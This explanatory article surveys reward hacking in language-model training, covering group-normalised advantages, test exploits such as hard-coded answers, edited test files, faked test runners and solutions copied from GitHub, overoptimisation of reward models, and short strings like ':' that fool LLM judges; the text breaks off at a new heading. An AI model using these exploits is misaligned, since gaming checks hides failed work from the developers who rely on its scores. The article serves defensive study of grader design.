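# Designing rewards for more capable policies: how tests, judges and scoring rules are exploited, and the defences

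## What does it mean to exploit a reward, and why must a designer think ahead?

In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces an output, a grader gives the output a score, called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use this method to teach large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) to program, solve mathematics problems and answer questions helpfully. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system earns the reward through behaviour its designers did not intend.

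NIST, the US standards institute, describes reward hacking as training that converges on unintended solutions with a high reward. In a 2025 discussion of AI models that cheat on evaluations, NIST sets aside whether a model understood the rules, because the measurement fails either way. The same convention suits training, where an output that scores well but fails the task is a hack regardless of what happened inside the model.

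A boat-racing agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same three targets, and scored about 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the race. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collected around 60 such cases. In one, a robot arm was rewarded for the height of a red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

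### How the training loop works

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, because they view it as a rule for choosing outputs. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and draws each from a range of probabilities, so the same question can produce many different answers. Training makes use of that variety. One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. It repeats four steps:

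1. Sample a group of answers to one question from the current policy.
2. Give each answer a reward.
3. Compare each reward with the rest of the group.
4. Adjust the model so that answers above the group's average become more probable and answers below it less probable.

DeepSeek-AI trained the first model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, or about 5.3 million answers in total. That is too many for any team of people to read, so a machine has to do the grading.

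The third step needs a little arithmetic. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a programming question, and each answer earns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Three pass. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) is 0.484. The *group-normalised advantage* of an answer is then:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

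Each passing answer gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each failing answer gets about −0.77. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, points out that the convention for the standard deviation matters slightly. These figures use the standard deviation calculated by dividing by the group size, as does the formula in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), a paper on video reasoning. Dividing by one less than the group size would give +1.21 and −0.72.

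Under this formula, if all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Otherwise, passing answers get a larger advantage when fewer of the group pass. When a share *p* passes, each passing answer gets √((1 − *p*)/*p*), which is +0.38 if seven of the eight pass and +2.65 if only one does. The formula therefore reinforces an exploit much more strongly on a question that the policy otherwise always fails than on an easy question.

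In the simplest version of the method in *DeepSeekMath*, every token of an answer receives the whole answer's advantage, so a positive advantage raises the probability of the entire text, including steps that contributed nothing to the mark. The method limits each update in two ways. It caps the gain from changing an answer's probability, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

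### What the designer wants and what the grader measures

The training loop uses only a number, not what the designer wants. The *true objective* is what the designer wants, which usually nobody can measure directly. The *proxy reward* is the number that training uses instead, and the *grader* is whatever produces that number. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives everyday examples of proxies: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code.

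Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define a reward as misspecified when it doesn't rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. A grader that adds ten points to every answer does no harm, because subtracting the group mean, as in the arithmetic above, removes them. The harm occurs when a worse answer scores as high as a better one, or higher. A *flaw* is a place where the grader gives a high score to an output that fails the true objective, and an *exploit* is a strategy that gains reward through a flaw.

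Graders come in three main kinds, and *DeepSeek-R1* used all of them.

- **Tests** check an output mechanically. For programming questions, DeepSeek-AI ran the code against a set of predefined test cases; for mathematics, a rule checked the final answer.
- **Learned judges** are models that grade other models' outputs. For general questions, where no mechanical check exists, the company trained one judge of helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers and one judge of safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Another language model had supplied the preferences between the pairs.
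- **Scoring rules** are formulas that turn observations or verdicts into a reward. DeepSeek-AI added together the scores for reasoning, for general quality and for language, the last being the share of words in the model's reasoning that belonged to the target language. A scoring rule can also be a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria that a judge marks as met or not met.

Each kind misses something: a test checks only a few inputs, a judge misses what the data behind it leaves out, and the language formula counts words whether or not they make sense. Wang and colleagues write that quite different behaviours therefore end up with the same score, so a poor grader can fail to distinguish a valid proof from a fabricated argument. Goodhart's law, which began as an observation about economic statistics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

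### Three tests and three ways to pass them

Suppose the policy must write a function that returns the median of a list, which is the middle value of the sorted list, or the average of the two middle values when the list has an even length. The question includes three tests: [3, 1, 2] should return 2, [5] should return 5, and [4, 1, 3, 2] should return 2.5. The grader runs the test file and awards 1 if the file reports three passes.

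One submission sorts the list and takes the middle, as the designer intended. A second looks up the answers:

```python
def median(xs):
    if xs == [3, 1, 2]: return 2
    if xs == [5]: return 5
    if xs == [4, 1, 3, 2]: return 2.5
    return 0
```

A third returns 0 for every list and also edits the test file, so that each comparison succeeds whatever the function returns.

| Submission | Reward | Result for 10, 20, 30 (median 20) | What the policy must be able to do |
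|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the list | 1 | 20 | Know or work out the algorithm |
| Looks up three answers | 1 | 0 | Read the examples and copy them |
| Edits the test file | 1 | 0 | Find the file, see that it decides the score, change it without breaking it |

The grader receives the same report of three passes from all three answers. If these were the only passing answers in the group of eight, each would get an advantage of +1.29, and the update would push the policy towards honest sorting, copying and tampering alike.

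This grader doesn't collect the information needed to tell them apart, and no single addition is enough. A fourth, hidden list exposes the lookup table, but it doesn't prevent tampering if it is stored in a file that the policy can edit. Locking the file stops the tampering but doesn't expose the lookup table.

The last column of the table matters as much as the reward, because which flaws a policy can exploit depends on the policy and its tools as well as on the grader. A weak model can copy three answers from a question. Editing the test file requires access to the file system and some understanding of how the grading works, so a model that can only return text cannot do it.

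In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied close counterparts of both shortcuts by training models on programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. In one set, the prompt showed example tests, and passing those alone earned full reward. In the other, the prompt named a function, `run_tests()`, that would evaluate the solution but did not show its code, so the policy could write its own version. In both sets, code that satisfied the weak check earned the same reward as code that passed the full test suite.

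### The problem of anticipation

A designer normally builds the grader before the training run and checks it on the outputs available at the time. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, gives an example. To build a grader for a software repair task, the team takes a real bug and its fix, and requires the tests to fail on the code before the fix and pass on the code after it. This check is sensible, but it covers only two outputs, and the policy will produce many others. The team acknowledges that the check does not guarantee that the tests match the task.

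The median example shows how a careful designer can still go wrong. Suppose she samples a hundred answers from today's policy. Some are right, some are wrong, and four are lookup tables. She adds a hidden fourth list to the tests, and the grader's verdicts then match hers on all hundred. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, is zero. None of the sampled answers edits the test file, because today's policy cannot find it, but after a thousand more training steps the policy can. The measured rate was accurate for the sampled answers, but training has since changed the answers the policy produces.

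Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm misses it and stays closer to what the designer meant. An imperfect reward can therefore look sound while the policy is weak. Learned judges have a similar problem. *DeepSeekMath* warns that as training goes on, the old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy.

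Developers of recent systems report that reward hacking is getting harder to prevent. The Qwen Team removed later commits from its code repositories because they could reveal the fix, and cut off network access where a task did not need it. It found these precautions insufficient on their own, because agents may discover shortcuts that people struggle to foresee as the agents improve. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

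*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as a policy's capability keeps growing. This is a broad claim to base on experience with coding agents, and whether it holds for every possible reward is partly a question for mathematical proof. The claim also doesn't imply that stronger models hack more often. Rogero finds that exploits have grown more sophisticated with capability, but that the evidence on their frequency is mixed. Sophistication may matter more to the designer than frequency, because a grader that has withstood many crude attempts may have no protection against a clever one.

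### Capability and optimisation pressure

A flawed reward can fail because of a policy's *capability*, meaning what it can find and carry out, or because of *optimisation pressure*, meaning how far training has pushed it towards high proxy reward. Researchers often measure this pressure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much the policy's output distribution differs from that of the starting policy. A policy that could edit the test file may never do so in a short run, while a much weaker policy, trained for long enough on the three visible tests, may end up writing lookup tables for nearly every question.

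When DeepSeek-AI trained a model using its judge of helpfulness, the reward rose as training continued, but the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. To limit the damage, the company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage of training, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

In practice the two are hard to separate, since training also teaches the policy new skills. Deng and colleagues came closer than most by comparing runs that started from the same policy and differed only in how the policy was trained. They recorded the *onset* of hacking, the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. Changing the learning rate (the size of each update), the order of the problems or the number of answers per question moved the onset substantially.

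Sampling more answers per question could make exploitation start earlier, because training can only reinforce an exploit that turns up in the sample. If one answer in 200 contains an exploit, a group of 16 answers includes at least one exploit about 8 percent of the time, and a group of 64 does about 27 percent of the time.

The order of the problems also mattered, though less obviously. Starting with easy problems, a common choice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploits. The advantage formula fits this explanation, since a lone passing answer gets the largest boost. They then used a simulator fitted to earlier runs to choose four other orderings. In real training, these delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6 percent on average compared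 with four standard orderings.

They also found that policies that hacked more before training did not necessarily reach the onset sooner, and some that rarely hacked at first reached it quickly. Counting exploits in the starting policy's answers is therefore a poor way to predict when the onset will come. The experiments used small models (0.6 and 4 billion parameters) and loopholes that the researchers left open on purpose, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems.

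## How do policies exploit tests?

Test-based rewards for programming usually start from an *issue* (a bug report or a request) that developers have already resolved. Open-source projects publish their history, which typically pairs each issue with the change that resolved it, including both new code and new tests. In one example from the web framework Django, the issue was a request for a new way to pass the database password to another program, and the developers' fix converted the password to text before passing it on.

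*SWE-Universe* (2026) describes the automated pipeline that turns entries like this into training tasks for the Qwen models. The pipeline separates the change into a *fix patch* (the new code) and a *test patch* (the new tests), then restores the project to its state before the fix. The policy receives the issue and the old code, and edits the code until it ends the attempt. A grading script then adds the tests, runs them, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

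In the Qwen Team's pipeline, an *agent* (a language model that can run commands and edit files) writes the grading script for each task. The script must fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, but it could do this without running the program, for example by searching the source for a line that only the fix contains. The pipeline therefore includes a detector that rejects scripts that never execute the code.

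The public benchmark SWE-bench works in much the same way. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem has two groups of tests, neither of which the model sees. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the fix is in place. The second passes both before and after the fix, and is there to catch damage to the rest of the program. Two later versions also appear below. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that software engineers screened by hand, and SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor with 731 public tasks. Benchmarks measure finished models, but many of their tests come from the same kind of source as training tests, so auditing a benchmark gives a fair idea of what a training reward would accept.

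### Tests that check too little

The original test for the Django task tried only one password, which was already text. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 patches that passed without converting the password to text, though they would fail if it were a number. Patches can also break other parts of a program unnoticed, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developers changed (*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, 2025).

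Leaving out the conversion looks like an ordinary oversight, but other patches are aimed at what the tests don't check. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-compression task where the test checked only that the compressed version was shorter. The model's patch shortened the data by cutting off the end, and the result was no longer a valid compressed file.

Many wrong solutions can pass a benchmark's tests. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified in two stages. They first wrote tests for code that the fix affected but the existing tests never ran. Then they had a language model write plausible but wrong patches that passed, and added tests to reject those. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or 19.8 percent. The top system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

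That count depends on the new tests being fair, which is hard to guarantee. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) inspected all 500 tasks before the main evaluation and found 53 with new tests tied to particular behaviour of the reference fix, which it revised or removed. Even the Django case is debatable. The issue asked for a particular way of passing the password, and a sceptic could say that the request didn't include support for numeric passwords.

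Yao and colleagues designed their audit to address this objection. One agent breaks the instruction into separate requirements, looks for any that a passing solution seems to miss, and writes a test for each suspected gap. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it. A second agent then checks, from the instruction alone, whether the task required the tested behaviour. The audit refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing solutions (34.4 percent).

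| Benchmark | Where the tests came from | Passing solutions | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | The original fix | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | Written for the benchmark | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | The original fix, with human review | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | Written for the benchmark | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | Written for the benchmark | 28 | 53.6% |

The headline figure depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied 1,240 of the 1,545 refutations. Without it the rate is 18.6 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, the one benchmark that both audits cover in full, the estimates are 7.6 and 19.8 percent, but the audits examined different models' solutions and applied different standards of fairness. These results seem to show that a noticeable share of passing solutions are wrong, but they don't support a single rate for all tests. The table also gives designers little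 reason to expect that writing new tests from scratch will solve the problem. DeepSWE's tests were written from scratch, although its tasks are also longer and leave more to check.

A smaller result in *TestJack* may matter more to anyone who must set a reward in advance. On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues tried writing extra tests from the instruction, the existing tests and the reference solution, before looking at any model's work. Those tests caught only 13.4 percent of the solutions that the full audit had refuted. Auditing a few actual solutions per task, and running the resulting tests on all the others, raised the figure to 72.4 percent, though the full audit agreed with only about half of this partial audit's rejections. Still, most of the gaps in the tests were found only after someone had a wrong solution to examine.

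### Tests that do not match the instruction

A test can also check something the instruction never asked for. OpenAI describes a SWE-bench Verified task whose instruction reports one bug in a mathematical function. The original change fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three, so a model that fixes only the reported bug fails. In another task, the tests import a helper function by a name that appears nowhere in the instruction, so valid solutions crash before the tests check their behaviour.

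OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 benchmark problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, since the model struggled with these problems, but even if every other problem were sound, about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems would be flawed. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro and audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's estimate that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and withdraws the recommendation.

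Tests that reject correct work and tests that accept bad work are connected problems in training, because rejecting correct work makes knowledge of the reference solution unusually valuable. If every honest solution to a question fails and a single run finds the original fix, that run gets the largest boost that the advantage formula can give. OpenAI saw a version of this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the instruction did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

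The Qwen Team built an agent to find such tasks before training. According to *The Verification Horizon*, the agent explores the project, runs commands and reads the tests, then judges whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests match it. In one mismatch that human annotators had found, the instruction described a physics package that failed to load when an optional library was missing, but the tests checked unrelated physics calculations. In another, the tests required a message containing the original developer's spelling mistake.

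The team compared the agent's verdicts with the human labels. *Precision* is the share of tasks the agent labelled as matching that people had also labelled as matching, and *recall* is the share of the human-labelled matches that the agent found.

| Information given to the agent | Precision on matching | Recall on matching |
|---|---|---|
| Task and environment only | 73.5% | 76.6% |
| Plus worked examples | 78.7% | 78.7% |
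| Plus worked examples and the reference fix | 75.9% | 87.2% |

The last version has the best balance of the two, but about a quarter of the tasks it labels as matching have mismatched tests. The middle version might be a better filter for keeping bad rewards out of training, though it discards more good tasks. Judging clarity was easier, with the last version reaching 100 percent precision and 83.1 percent recall.

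Filtering still helped. The team trained a Qwen-Turbo model with and without the filter, and the filtered run did better on SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. Using the agent, the team also found that bad tasks were much more common among those the policy never solved than among those it solved often, so a designer who keeps unsolved tasks because they look challenging may be keeping broken ones.

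### Answers within reach of the policy

Even when the tests are thorough and fair, a policy may pass them by finding the answer instead of working it out. The tasks come from public projects, so the original fix already exists, and preparing a task often leaves a copy or trace of it where the policy can find it. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model across many environments, says that some environments contained the project's later history. In 519 of 2,698 tasks from one collection, the finished code was still on the project's main branch. Sixty environments returned some form of the reference answer to the model, most often through feedback or error messages. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) adds that building a project with the fix applied can leave behind files that reveal the fix.

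When developers block one exploit, the policy often finds another. After the *Avalon-M1* developers removed the later history from one set of tasks, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or its fix from the internet. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, against 0.05 for the rest. The gap is large, but the two groups may also have differed in other ways. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with repairing benchmark tasks in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. A repair could block the exact route a model had used but leave the same information available by another, so they now test each repair with fresh attempts as well as a replay of the old exploit.

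*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repaired version of the benchmark, reports that one leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub, which hosts the projects, on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. So copying made the difference on about a third of the tasks, and on the rest the model could apparently do the work but copied anyway. A reward based only on the final code cannot distinguish these cases, so it reinforces searching for the solution in both.

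### Changes to the tests or the grader

The remaining possibility is to skip the task and change what produces the score. Dan and colleagues found that the original SWE-Bench Pro grader ran in the same workspace that the agent had just used. The grader restored the test files, but not the programs that run them. They wrote a script that left the project's code unchanged and replaced one of those programs with a fake that reported success, and the script earned full marks. In a related case, some models could not download a software component that their solution needed and, without prompting, forged one outside the project's own files.

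The fix is to save only the agent's changes to the project, apply them to a clean copy, and run the tests there. This excludes forged components and altered programs outside the saved changes. It cannot catch a forgery within those changes, so Dan and colleagues inspect them separately.

Isolation alone is not enough when the grader measures something other than correctness. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) attacked early versions of their graders, some of which reward faster code. One program stored earlier outputs and returned them for repeated inputs, which made an encryption function appear 194 times faster, compared with a real speedup of 38 times for the reference solution. The graders now vary the input on every timed call.

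A ban on changing test files would also block legitimate edits. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, every correct solution updates a sample configuration file that the tests use. The old grader could not apply its own version of that file over the agent's, and the conflict disrupted grading. Such conflicts affected 44 runs across the benchmark.

### Which shortcuts paid off in Qwen's training

The audits above show which wrong answers a grader would accept, while *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, June 2026) reports what a policy tried during training and how often it passed. An automated reviewer read the full record of each Qwen-Turbo run, including commands, opened files, network use and edits, and marked seven kinds of behaviour. Overall, 59.99 percent of runs passed the tests.

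| Behaviour | Share of runs | Passed | Difference from 59.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 |
| Looking up the fix in outside sources | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
| Shaping the patch around how the grader works | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
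| Changing the tests or expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |
| Changing the test setup or environment | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |

Before these runs, the team had already taken precautions against leaks through later commits and network access, and the table suggests that they worked against those leaks. The policy still searched the project's history in about a fifth of runs, but those runs passed slightly less often than average, as one would expect if the history no longer contained the answer. Retrieving a solution from somewhere else still helped the policy pass. The team concludes that preparing the environment can remove the advantage of known leaks, but cannot by itself stop a policy that actively looks for answers.

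That reading is plausible, but the table has no matching figures from before the hardening, so it cannot show how much advantage the team removed. The marks also include some normal practice. One run counted as changing the tests because the model had added a separate file to reproduce the bug. The frequencies therefore count possible shortcuts and overstate outright cheating.

A below-average pass rate doesn't prove that a shortcut is harmless either. Suppose half of all runs attempt an easy question, where none takes a shortcut and 90 percent pass. The other half attempt a hard question, where half of the runs take a shortcut. Those runs pass 50 percent of the time, while the honest ones pass 10 percent of the time. The overall pass rate is 60 percent, so the shortcut looks ten points worse than average, even though it succeeds five times as often as honest work on the hard question. Group-based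 training compares answers to the same question, so it would reinforce the shortcut. Policies may well turn to shortcuts mainly when they are stuck, and the pooled figures in the table would then hide the shortcut's advantage.

How often a behaviour is rewarded also matters. About 15 percent of all runs fitted the code to the visible tests and passed, while about 3 percent retrieved a solution and passed. A designer who looked only for positive differences would miss fitting to the visible tests, which occurred in five times as many rewarded runs as retrieval.

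Stricter limits on retrieval than the Qwen Team's appear possible. Dan and colleagues let their agents contact only the model while working, and reopened the network only for grading, because 32 tasks needed downloads then. All 642 tasks remained solvable. In training, *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) enforces network limits from a separate process that the policy cannot modify. But some tasks need outside information, so the designer has to judge how the policy used its access. The Qwen Team therefore added a monitor that reads the record of each run and penalises suspicious searches.

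## How do policies exploit learned judges?

Mechanical checks become harder to write as answers become less uniform. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers for mathematics. Answers that passed were almost always correct, but the checkers rejected about 14 percent of correct answers. Such rules can fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", for example. For advice, essays or the look of a web page, there may be no rule to write, which leaves learned judges.

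### Two kinds of judge

A *reward model* is a language model adapted to output a single number for an answer. To build one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompts, record which answer in each pair people preferred, and fit the model so that preferred answers tend to score higher. Training a policy against such a model is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The standard formula for the fitting is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write in this form, where R is the score:

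P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose A half the time. A lead of one point raises that to 73 percent, and a lead of three points to 95 percent. Fitting adjusts the model to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. The formula has no term for truth, so the model learns whatever features of a text help predict which answer people chose.

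The other kind of judge is a language model asked for a verdict. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which the prompt contains the question, the policy's answer and a reference answer. The judge outputs YES or NO, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. *Generative* judges write reasoning before the verdict, while *discriminative* judges give the verdict directly.

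Both kinds of learned judge are reliable only on the sort of answers they were fitted or checked on. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates this with length. Suppose longer answers were always better in the comparison data. A reward model fitted to that data will learn that longer is better. A policy trained against it will then write answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps, and the score will keep going up. In effect, the judge measures how plausible an answer looks by the standards of its training data, and training moves the policy's answers away from that data.

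### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured how far one can optimise against a reward model before real quality suffers. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers against a small model and tracked the large model's score as the *gold label*, a more trustworthy measure that the optimisation did not use.

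They optimised with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n sampling*, which involves no training. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

The law describes true quality as a function of *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, that divergence depends only on n:

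KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With quality set to zero at the start, the two curves are:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α is roughly the gain from each unit of distance, and β is how quickly that gain shrinks as distance grows. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning form probably fails very close to zero distance, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

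For best-of-n sampling, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β). Quality peaks there, with a value of α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain has fallen back to zero.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25 (illustrative round numbers, not fitted values), the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to about 147 answers.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
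| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is fairly flat near its peak. Sampling 16 answers gives 90 percent of the possible gain, and going past the peak to 1,000 loses only 5 percent of it. But someone who trusts the reward model and samples 60,000 answers loses a third of the gain, even as its score keeps rising.

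For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so quality peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where its value is β times that distance. The peak is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.72 to d = 4.48 and raises its value from 1.36 to 1.79. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller β, while α stayed nearly constant under reinforcement learning, so even a modest improvement in the judge could allow much more training.

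Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to the length problem above, in which the policy reaches answers where the judge's rule of thumb no longer holds. Random error in the scores cannot explain why quality falls instead of just levelling off. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width, then an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, one point above average in true quality. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but answers with higher scores are still better on average.

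The experiment's gold label was itself a model's score, so the curves don't measure any gap between the labels and what people want. Distances from the starting policy also can't be compared between methods, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement.

### Stopping early, penalties and ensembles

Early stopping picks a point on the curve without changing the curve itself. The judge's score doesn't show where the peak is, so the designer needs gold labels for at least a sample of answers produced during training.

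A distance penalty is more common. The policy's reward becomes the judge's score minus λ ln(p/p₀), where p is the answer's current probability, p₀ is its probability under the starting policy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3λ. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not measurably improve answers at a given distance from the starting policy. It made training settle earlier on the same curve of quality against distance, much as stopping early would. They warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

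In an ensemble, developers replace the single judge with several reward models and use either their average score or the lowest one. Suppose three judges give an honest answer 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and give an exploit 3.0, 0.5 and 0.2 because only the first judge has the flaw. The exploit wins on the average, 1.23 to 1.00, but loses on the minimum, 0.2 to 0.9. In the law, an ensemble that works should lower β and so push the peak further out. But if all three judges learned from the same data that longer is better, they will all overrate a long answer, and neither the average nor the minimum will help.

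Results for ensembles have been mixed. Wolf and colleagues tested the minimum as well as the average because averaging had brought only limited improvements in earlier work. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) lists ensembles among the methods that can reduce overoptimisation. It cites a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) subtitled "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

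Later work also tested the law on training methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that these methods overoptimise too, and that the reinforcement-learning curve fits them well. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the exact formula probably matters less than the rise and fall that both curves describe.

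Aouad and colleagues conclude that the gain achievable by optimising a policy with preference data grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence from the starting policy. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and, in their model, gives no information about any others. The judge can therefore do no better than pick the best of those answers, and the best of many random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

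Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from a thousand to a million doubles log M. By this rule, that doubles the divergence worth allowing but raises the best achievable quality by only about 41 percent. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak quality for the smallest judge, compared with 99.0 percent for a plain logarithm and 57.1 percent for a straight line. The results for that judge therefore give little reason to prefer the formula to a plain logarithm. These experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool and did not train a policy.

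### Strings that judges accept as correct

Training against a language-model judge can fail abruptly, unlike the gradual bend of the overoptimisation curve. Zhao and colleagues discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed and the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. These answers typically contained only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, consistently marked them as correct, even though its prompt included the reference answer.

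The researchers then tried ten such strings, including a blank space and a colon, on a range of judges, using five sets of questions. The table shows how often each judge accepted the strings and how accurate it was on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary answers.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty strings accepted, average | Worst single case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
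| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate on ordinary answers, yet one accepted empty strings more than four times as often as the other. Benchmarks of ordinary answers don't reveal this flaw because they contain few if any answers like ":". Bigger judges are not reliably safer either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models of 7 to 14 billion parameters combined good accuracy with low false-positive rates, but the false-positive rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

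Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge compares only the answer with the reference, cut Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate on grade-school arithmetic from 87.6 percent to zero. This may be because a capable judge given the question solves it, finds that the reference is right, and outputs YES without really assessing the policy's answer. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts had inconsistent effects, and made the 7-billion-parameter judge much worse on arithmetic.

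The details of the prompt seem to matter a lot. Huang and colleagues tested the same Qwen2.5-72B with a different prompt, other mathematics problems and a partly different set of strings, and the average acceptance rate was only 1.2 percent. The false-positive rate therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model, so a designer has to measure it on the exact set-up used in training.

These particular strings are also becoming less of a problem. Zhao and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter judge with 20,000 extra examples, each containing only the opening sentence of a solution and labelled as wrong. This adversarial training reduced the average acceptance rate to 0.1 percent without reducing agreement with human graders. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 types of string on a newer judge, Qwen3.6-35B, which accepted essentially only one.

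### The more accurate judge that failed

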